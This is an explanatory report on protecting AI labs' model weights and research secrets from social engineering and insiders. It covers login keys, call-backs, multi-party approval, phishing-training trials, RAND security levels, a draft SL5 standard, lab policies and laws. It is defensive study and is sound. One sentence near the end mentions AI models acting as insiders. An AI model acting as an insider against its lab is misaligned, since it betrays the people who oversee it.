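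A key protects an account only if no weaker login method also opens it. In August 2025, Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down* demonstrated a relay page that makes Microsoft's login service treat the victim's browser as unable to use keys. The service then offers other methods, the victim picks one, and the attacker captures the session token as usual. Proofpoint had not seen criminals do this, probably because many accounts have weaker protection and are easier to attack.

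Some attackers ask employees to bypass phishing-resistant logins. *Threat actors* (Winterford, 2025) describes attackers who posed as a company's chief executive on Slack and asked employees to sign in without Okta FastPass, one such login. Others told employees with wide access to unplug their security keys, or sent them to pages that made the keys seem broken. Winterford argues that the login system should refuse every weaker method, so that an employee who agrees to the request still can't carry it out. He works for Okta, which sells FastPass, but this defence applies to any phishing-resistant login.

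Even a strictly enforced security key doesn't stop an employee from approving a malicious app after a proper login, or malware from stealing the session token on her laptop. Removing the weaker login methods also creates a practical problem, because administrators usually keep them for people who have lost their keys.

### Confirming who is asking

An employee who gets an unexpected request can hang up and ring the supposed colleague on a number from the staff directory. A cloned voice is then useless, because the real colleague answers. The number mustn't come from the caller, because an accomplice might answer it. The employee also has to make the check before acting on the request. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, but only after making all 15 transfers.

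A call-back fails if the attacker has taken over the colleague's phone number, as criminals did with the number linked to the SEC's X account. A message in the company chat is weaker still, since the attacker may be using the colleague's account. Staff may also skip the call because it feels rude to doubt a director. If the lab requires a call-back for every request of a certain kind, such as a change in permissions, staff can make the call without suggesting that they suspect anyone.

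Colleagues can also agree on a code word in person and ask for it on unexpected calls. The Ferrari executive's question about a book served the same purpose without preparation. But using a code word reveals it, so an impostor could ring one colleague, get them to say the word, and use it to convince another. Giving each pair of people their own word would prevent this, but a team of ten would need 45 words and a department of 100 would need 4,950.

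Cryptography lets a caller prove they know a secret without saying it. In *CallShield* (2026), two people's devices share a secret key. One device sends a random challenge, and the other combines it with the key and returns the result, which the first device checks. The system hides these exchanges in the sound of the call. An attacker who has recorded an earlier call cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. A perfect voice clone also fails unless the attacker has stolen the key. The system confirms only that the right device is on the line, so it offers no protection if the person holding that device is an insider or is acting under threat.

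A lab can rely much less on spotting impostors if it acts only on requests that staff file in its internal systems after logging in with a security key. A caller could then ask for a change but not authorise one. Someone with a stolen session token could still file a request, so the most sensitive requests would need a new login or a second person's approval.

### Getting back into a locked account

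Account recovery needs the strictest identity check, as the resets reportedly made by phone at Clorox and MGM Resorts suggest. The safest alternative to a phone reset is for the employee to come to an office, where someone compares their face with their staff record and hands them a new key. An attacker would then have to appear in person and on camera, which rules out nearly all attackers who work from abroad.

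For remote staff, the help desk can ask the employee's manager to confirm the request. The desk has to look up the manager's number itself, and the manager has to speak to the employee rather than approve a notification. This is weaker than an office visit, because an impostor can ring the manager first with the same story about a lost phone. The desk can add a day's delay and alert the employee's existing devices, so the real employee has a chance to object. It can also restrict the recovered account to email and chat until the employee has visited an office.

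A spare security key prevents most lockouts. If a lab has 3,000 employees and one in 20 loses a key each year, the lab has 150 account recoveries. At half a day each, they take up 75 working days a year. If nine in ten of those employees have a spare at home, the total falls to 7.5 days. These figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a lab could probably require an in-person visit to recover an account, even if an engineer occasionally misses a morning's work.

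### Testing a face on a live call

A company that has to confirm someone's identity by video can ask them to perform actions that are difficult for face-swapping software to reproduce. The company still has to detect the fake, but the actions make that easier. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested the idea in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two face-swapping programs in the other 72. They sat still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face.

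The researchers scored the video with an existing detector that had not been trained on either program. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.878 while people sat still and averaged 0.988 across the actions. Head turns seemed to help most, but with only six volunteers the differences between actions are uncertain. Covering the face, a commonly recommended test, made one program's fakes harder to detect. That program's feature for keeping hands looking natural may explain this, but the researchers did not test the program with the feature off.

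People using a face swap also typically took about a second longer to complete the actions. An employee on an ordinary video call could easily mistake that delay for a slow connection.

The complete system missed 2.8 percent of the fakes and rejected 11.1 percent of the genuine sessions. If 1 in 100 people taking the test were impostors, only about 8 percent of the people it rejected would be impostors. That error rate might be acceptable for account recovery, where a rejected employee can come to the office instead, but it would be unacceptable at the start of every meeting. The test also cannot detect an impostor who keeps the camera off.

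### Requiring a second approver

Multi-party authorization forces an impostor to deceive more than one person. If each of two approvers has a 2 percent chance of believing a false request, and they judge it independently, the chance of deceiving both is 0.04 percent. Over 100 attempts, an impostor would have an 87 percent chance of deceiving a single approver at least once, but only a 4 percent chance of deceiving two approvers on the same attempt.

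Suppose the attacker poses as the chief executive and tells both approvers the same story in the same chat. The first approver still has a 2 percent chance of believing it. If the first agrees, the second sees a familiar name, a consistent story and a colleague's approval, and may have an 80 percent chance of agreeing too. The chance of deceiving both is then 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 percent. That is 40 times the 0.04 percent chance if they decided independently, and close to the 2 percent chance with only one approver.

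Two thefts of cryptocurrency show how attackers defeat this kind of rule. Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange, let any two of five trusted people approve changes to its system. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), people working for a North Korean group posed as a trading firm and began meeting Drift's staff in autumn 2025. They attended conferences, joined working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They used malicious software and the trust they had built to get two of the five to sign transactions in advance. The two signers did not realise that these transactions handed over control of the exchange. On 1 April 2026 the group took about $285 million within minutes.

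Bybit, another exchange, required at least three people to approve transfers from its main store of funds, but they all relied on the same website to see what they were approving. In February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer, and Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that attackers had altered the website after compromising the computer of a developer at Bybit's supplier. Bybit's chief executive said that every signer saw the same false screen, with the correct web address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also points to the signers' shared reliance on that website.

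Crowell & Moring, a law firm, recommends requiring approval from a majority of approvers, such as three of five. That would have made the attack on Drift harder, but the attack on Bybit succeeded even though Bybit already required three people. The firm's other suggestion, a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a major action takes effect, seems more useful because it gives anyone in the company time to notice a problem. A lab could accept such a delay for exporting model weights, which should rarely be urgent, but not for stopping an intrusion.

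A lab can make approvals more independent by choosing the second approver at random from another team, so that the attacker can't prepare that person in advance. If Drift's system had picked two of the five people at random, the chance of picking the two whom the attackers had deceived would have been one in ten. The second approver should also contact the requester directly instead of relying on the first approver's account.

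A 2020 Google book on building secure systems describes two further weaknesses in approval rules. The first is that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager's request, and the book warns that approval rules have little value unless people can say no. It suggests independent audits of some approvals and a way to refer doubtful requests to a security team. The second is that approvers may all use the same kind of workstation, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. Google's answer is to have the person making a very risky request confirm it on a separate, more tightly secured phone. This protects against compromised workstations but not against a malicious insider, who would confirm the request.

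Google also applies the principle to software. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes an automatic check on new code and settings that helps prevent any employee acting alone from reaching user data without authorisation and a stated reason. The check also applies to an outsider using an employee's stolen login. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* advise customers to have two administrators approve sensitive changes, so that someone who takes over one administrator's account can't lock out the others.

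### Limiting what a stolen account can do

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires. It limits what an attacker gains by deceiving someone, though it doesn't make the deception less likely. Google's book suggests tying access to a specific task, such as an open support ticket, and ending it when the task is done. If an engineer needs a sensitive data store for six hours a week, permanent access exposes it through her account for all 168 hours, and temporary access for less than 4 percent of that time. An attacker can still wait for those hours or request access in her name, but a request gives an approver the chance to ask questions.

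Restricting access discourages curiosity and slows work. Google's book argues that broad access to source code lets engineers learn, fix problems outside their own team and notice bad code that others have written. It recommends strict limits for sensitive data and looser ones elsewhere. Lab researchers may find this hard to apply, because the code a new colleague would learn the most from may also be the code a rival most wants.

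Managed devices are laptops and phones that the lab sets up and controls. If the lab accepts logins only from these devices, an attacker can't use a stolen password from their own computer. Winterford notes that FastPass also checks the device when someone tries to reuse a stolen session token, and that Okta's software can sign the user out of connected services. The lab can also prevent staff from installing unapproved programs. The fake page sent to Cloudflare's employees was designed to download remote-control software after the login step. No employee got that far, but Cloudflare expected that its device protection would have blocked the installation. Tight control annoys researchers who want to try new tools, and it doesn't stop someone from describing their work to a stranger on a personal phone.

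Monitoring helps when the other defences have failed. Cloudflare searched for login attempts that failed only at the security key and identified three employees who had entered their passwords. It then reset those passwords and ended the employees' sessions. A thief who uses a real account slowly, from the right kind of device, is much harder to distinguish from the account's owner. Monitoring is most valuable against insiders, since they have genuine keys and answer their own phones when a colleague calls back.

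### What training can and cannot do

Companies commonly train staff by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned the employees to five groups. After clicking, four groups saw different kinds of lesson and the fifth saw only an error page. Each month for eight months, the organisation sent every employee one of ten fake phishing emails.

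Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Which email they received mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, while almost 31 percent fell for one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

Averaged over the ten emails, about 14 percent of untrained employees clicked, compared with 12 percent of trained ones. A difference this small would barely hinder an attacker. If an attacker wrote to ten people who each decided independently, training would reduce the chance of at least one click from about 77 percent to 72 percent.

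The effect was weak partly because few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests than those who left it unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, although finishing a non-interactive lesson had no similar benefit. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked.

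*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier trial, had an even worse result. Of the employees offered a voluntary lesson, 801 clicked on two or more test emails, compared with 647 of those not offered one. The researchers suspected that the lesson made some people overconfident, or that they thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

The main evidence for training comes from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies owned by the same group. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short lesson before returning to normal work. The test emails' success rate halved within six months. But the programme covered all staff, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The success rate of individual emails ranged from zero to 36 percent, so a run of weaker emails could have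 produced much of the fall. The companies may have benefited from compulsory training, but the study can't show by how much, so the randomised trial at UC San Diego Health deserves more weight.

All these studies measured whether people avoided clicking, but training can also teach people to report suspicious messages. Recognition alone keeps an attacker out only if every recipient resists, whereas one early report can protect everyone else. Cloudflare's employees began reporting the fake texts within about a minute. Two minutes later, the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the site, and six minutes after that it warned all staff.

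A higher reporting rate would help most against small, targeted campaigns. At the 5.6 percent reporting rate that Hydari and colleagues measured, ten emails would have a 44 percent chance of producing at least one report. If training raised the rate to 20 percent, the chance would be 89 percent. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, so their trial doesn't show whether training can achieve this.

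Hydari and colleagues found that, at the university they studied, clicking on one test email and seeing the lesson made people slightly more likely to click on the next. Lessons that urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed this effect, while lessons that pointed out the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. People who had reported one test email reported the next one 43 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for everyone else. The gap probably reflects differences between people as well as habit.

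Staff will report their own mistakes only if they don't expect punishment. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees who had entered their passwords. It encourages staff to report anything suspicious, even though someone has to read every report and more than 90 percent turn out to be harmless. Reporting can't help when nobody is suspicious, as when a researcher enjoys a long conversation with a supposed academic.

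### Comparing the defences

The ratings in the table are judgements based on this evidence, and they assume that the lab allows no exceptions.

| Defence | False calls | False messages and login pages | Help desks and suppliers | Insiders | Time and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security keys with no weaker fallback | None | Strong against false login pages | Weak if a help desk can register a new key | None | Seconds per login; lockouts when people lose keys |
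| Call-back on a known number | Strong | Strong if staff call before acting | Strong for resets | None | A few minutes per request |
| Code words | Good until an outsider learns the word | Limited | Limited | None | Seconds to use; hard to maintain in large groups |
| Signed requests | Strong | Strong unless the attacker has the sender's device or session | Strong where the supplier uses them | None | Setup for each person, then seconds |
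| Account recovery in person | None | None | Strong at the lab's own help desk | None | Half a day or more; worst for remote staff |
| Challenges on video | Moderate for faces, none for voices | None | Useful for remote recovery | None | Under a minute; rejects some genuine staff |
| Multi-party authorization | Strong if approvers check separately | Strong if approvers check separately | Strong if it covers their access | Strong against one insider | Minutes to days per action |
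| Least privilege and temporary access | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Repeated access requests; slower collaboration |
| Managed devices and monitoring | Weak | Good against stolen logins | Limited outside the lab | Moderate | Fewer tools for staff; alarms to investigate |
| Training to detect | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Minutes per lesson for everyone who clicks |
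| Training to report | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate if suppliers take part | Moderate if colleagues notice something | Many harmless reports to read |

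## What security standards ask of labs and what labs have adopted

How many of these defences a lab needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's two reports contain the most detailed public guidance. Each describes five levels of protection, numbered to match the five grades of attacker. The 2024 report covers model weights and uses levels SL1 to SL5. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers research secrets and uses insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

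### What each level asks of people

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at the third must also do everything the first two require. The table lists the main measures that affect staff.

| Level | Attacker | To protect weights | Added to protect research secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | MFA, least privilege, basic security training for new staff | Almost nothing about people |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Security keys for sensitive actions, regular compulsory training, strict remote-work rules | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers, whistleblower protection |
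| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, multi-party authorization, fewer people with access | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | Integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors, ban on unauthorised devices | Two-person access, reporting of relationships, travel rules, compulsory holidays, review of publications |
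| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, protection for executives and others at risk | Government-style clearance, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

The biggest change for weights comes at SL3, the first level that limits what an impostor can do after getting in. SL2 already defeats most fake login pages by requiring security keys. At SL3, RAND recommends that staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and that security testers play the part of insiders. It points out that measures against insiders also hinder an outsider who poses as one or takes over an employee's device.

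RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Restricted software eases the conflict because fewer researchers then need direct access to the weights.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Making the layers independent is the hard part. Bybit's three approvers, for example, all relied on one website, so they amounted to a single layer.

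For research secrets, the central measure is dividing the work into compartments. At ISL2, staff do this informally, by telling colleagues only what they need to know. At ISL3, each compartment has its own list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare to practice at security-conscious defence contractors. ISL4 adds rules that match the ways recruiters work. Staff must report their relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They must also take holidays, because a stand-in may notice something the absent employee was hiding. If a state still manages to plant an employee, the compartments should confine the spy to one area of research.

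At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly hard for AI research.

A lab can choose different security levels for its weights and its research secrets. It might protect the weights to the fourth level and the secrets only to the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

Neither report is legally binding, and nobody certifies labs against the levels. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Under the later report, each lab decides which security level each of its secrets needs.

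### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into requirements that a lab could start building towards. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs. The first version, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

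The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. It aims to protect the weights, the lab's research and software, the data that goes into its models and the answers they produce. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, secure chips and a vetting programme.

Under the draft, the lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection, inside shielded rooms called Red Zones. The weights would be stored in smaller enclaves within that network, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. An attacker with a stolen password could not log in from outside, and staff working on the network could not open a fake login page on the internet.

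The lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and people in the top two levels would also be interviewed. The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at the fourth level would also have to give notice of travel, and those at the fifth would also face restrictions after leaving the lab.

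A recruiter who approached someone just after a screening could have more than a year before the next one. The draft therefore also requires continuous monitoring and lets the lab suspend a person's access when warning signs appear.

The draft would require two people to approve any operation on the weights, including at least one custodian, its term for staff at the highest level. Only custodians could enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

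The escort rule is meant to keep the group of trusted staff small, but it could end up enlarging it. Researchers can use the isolated network only from inside a Red Zone, so each of them must either be a custodian or have one nearby. If 500 researchers needed the network and each custodian could escort five of them, the lab would need 100 custodians, well above the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted for access to weights. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a custodian in an office would not necessarily be able to read the weights.

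Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help through classified contracts or new legal powers. They also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring. Later versions of their work will map the requirements onto existing government standards and will probably deal more directly with AI models that act as insiders.

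The draft has no section on staff training. This fits its focus on preparations that take a long time, since a lab can start a training course in weeks. But a researcher who leaves a Red Zone can still describe an idea to a friendly stranger. The draft addresses this risk with vetting, contact reports and travel notices, which depend heavily on the researcher's honesty.

### What Anthropic has adopted

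Anthropic has published more about its security than the other two labs, which makes it easier to assess but doesn't show that it is better protected. In October 2024 Anthropic described controls that it planned to introduce as its models became more dangerous. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned several clearance levels for staff, fake model weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its premises for listening devices.

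Many of these plans belonged to a package called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the move as preparation for models that were increasingly likely to need these protections. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and had begun to limit how fast data could leave its systems.

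Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that the standard had to stop. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still covered criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods. It excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

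"Sophisticated" here described anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. The standard therefore applied to an outside criminal who used a deceived employee's account, but not to an employee with that access who decided to steal the weights.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company falls short even of the narrower standard. Anthropic promised to stop corporate spies, which would include any working for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and it runs its models on those companies' computers. One reply is that cloud company employees with access to the machines count as insiders, and so fall under the exclusion. Outsiders can't inspect the data centres, so the dispute is about what a footnote in the policy means.

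In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4. It also recommends controls that would hold against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. That goes well beyond the 2025 standard, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone.

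Anthropic has also set public goals, which it treats as targets rather than firm commitments. By 1 January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of attacks or worrying behaviour by insiders. By July 2027, it aims to have made most of the security improvements on a long, confidential list.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists two other projects among the candidates in February 2026 for a programme of ambitious security research. One was a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs, and the other was a project to identify and protect the company's most valuable research secrets. Anthropic chose two technical projects instead, a prototype of an isolated research environment and a way to verify which model produced an answer. Its counterintelligence hiring suggests that it may be working on vetting elsewhere,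 but it has set no public target for vetting.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted

OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web, mentioned limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. OpenAI did not disclose how many people had access to the weights or which attackers the measures were meant to stop.

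OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework uses its own two standards, High and Critical, instead of RAND's levels. If a model became capable enough to need the Critical standard, OpenAI would stop developing it until the company had worked out what that standard required.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets for whole systems, so they don't show which measures staff already work under. The first version, from May 2024, was more specific about people, describing a level at which nobody outside the core research team could access the raw weights on their own authority.

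All three labs leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. Google DeepMind argues that strict security at one lab has much less value to society if others don't follow, and OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The argument is stronger for misuse than for theft, because one lab's refusal to help users do something dangerous achieves less if another lab allows it. A spy who can't steal the best model from one lab, however, may have to settle for a weaker model from another.

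### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since 2 August 2026. The act does not define "adequate", so the details come from a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

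A company that signs the code must name the attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. A draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version does not use RAND's levels. The measures it calls for include MFA, a review of access rights at least every six months, training on how to recognise and report insider threats, and background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. Companies may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

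The code is unusual in mentioning social engineering by name, but the remedy it suggests is email filtering. Filtering would help against a campaign like SweetSpecter's, but not against a phone call that uses a cloned voice.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about whether they do. The law doesn't specify particular controls, so a lab could comply without requiring a second approver or running an insider-threat programme, as long as it followed its framework.

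New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026 it closely follows the Californian law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.

Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy who copied a model and used it quietly would not trigger a report. Companies that follow the EU code must report a theft of weights within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US law also treat the theft itself as a critical incident. None of these rules treats the loss of a training method this way, though research secrets are probably easier to obtain by deception than weights.

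### Can a working lab reach SL5?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more as the levels rose.

The main argument for trying is that a lab can't wait until it needs shielded rooms or a redesigned chip, because it can't produce either within a month. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants labs to prepare now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to full protection within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues add that the most advanced models will increasingly be valuable for the research they do inside the lab. If so, isolating them would cost less than isolating a product with a billion users.

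Sceptics can point out that a lab selling access to a model needs a copy on machines connected to the internet, and that a thief will choose the least protected copy. RAND thought that labs needed more research before they could serve customers at SL5. The isolated network in the 2026 draft covers development, training and internal use, so a lab that followed it might have to withhold its best model from customers or guard the copy they use less strictly.

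Anthropic's experience offers some evidence for both sides. In May 2026, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to see how much productivity it would lose, and announced that it would soon run some models in isolation. It has not published the size of the productivity loss. It also put little effort into the physical security that an isolated site would need, and the prototypes did not test whether researchers would accept the restrictions for years.

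Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force is preparing for that situation, but its target is 2028 or 2029, which could be too late. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security already lags behind the models that labs use internally. Labs look able to isolate some models within a year or so, but not to bring a whole research company up to SL5 in that time.

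### What secrecy costs

The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strict security measures had high costs. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret was worth the disruption. People with a background in intelligence considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms justified the expense.

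The best argument for secrecy is that research ideas leak easily and a lab can't know in advance which small finding will matter most. A lab that protects only a few obvious secrets may therefore leave the most valuable one exposed. A state that steals a method can also use it without the original lab's safeguards.

Compartments also stop useful conversations. An engineer may spend weeks on a problem that a colleague in another compartment has already solved. If a lab employs 1,000 researchers and each loses 5 percent of their working time to compartments, the lab loses the equivalent of 50 people. The 5 percent figure is an assumption, but a lab racing a rival would notice a loss of that size. Strict rules on travel, relationships and publishing may also drive away people who can easily find work elsewhere.

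The public also loses when researchers can't publish freely, because they can't warn others about a flaw they have found in a common safety method, and outside scientists have less to examine. ISL4's required review of publications before release also lets a lab hold back embarrassing results along with valuable ones.

A lab could reduce these drawbacks by separating the methods that make models more capable from evidence about whether the models are safe, and by publishing the evidence more freely. Some findings belong to both groups, because a detailed account of how a lab corrected a model's behaviour may reveal how it trains models. But a lab can still protect its methods without hiding all of its safety evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection as early as ISL2, so they evidently consider secrecy compatible with internal dissent.

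### Can outsiders check a lab's claims?

Labs have a good reason not to publish every detail of their security, because a list of systems that still lack a second approver, for example, would help a thief choose a target. Anthropic removes parts of the public version of its security goals to avoid revealing too much to attackers about its current defences. However, every full-time employee receives the full version, so an employee recruited by an attacker could pass it on.

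Critics reply that the public has to trust a company to judge itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its models' safety and then decides what counts as good. The same objection applies to the draft SL5 standard, which would let a lab's security chief approve its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

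Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its regular reports on the risks of its models. Reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, would see a nearly complete version, publish their opinion and comment on whether the cuts made for the public version were reasonable. The policy automatically requires such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating research and the public version leaves out important information. In other cases, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a review, but the results may stay private. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. Anthropic has also committed to giving some independent evaluators deeper access from inside the company.

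Reading a report is a limited way to check security, because a policy may require two approvers while the second accepts every request without looking. An outsider could learn more by hiring testers to phone the help desk, pose as a new contractor or ask for temporary access to weights in an engineer's name. RAND recommends such tests from SL3 upwards. The lab could publish how many attempts succeeded and how long it took to notice them, without revealing which employee or system had failed. One good result would not prove that the lab could stop a patient intelligence service, but repeated tests would show whether staff follow the lab's announced rules.
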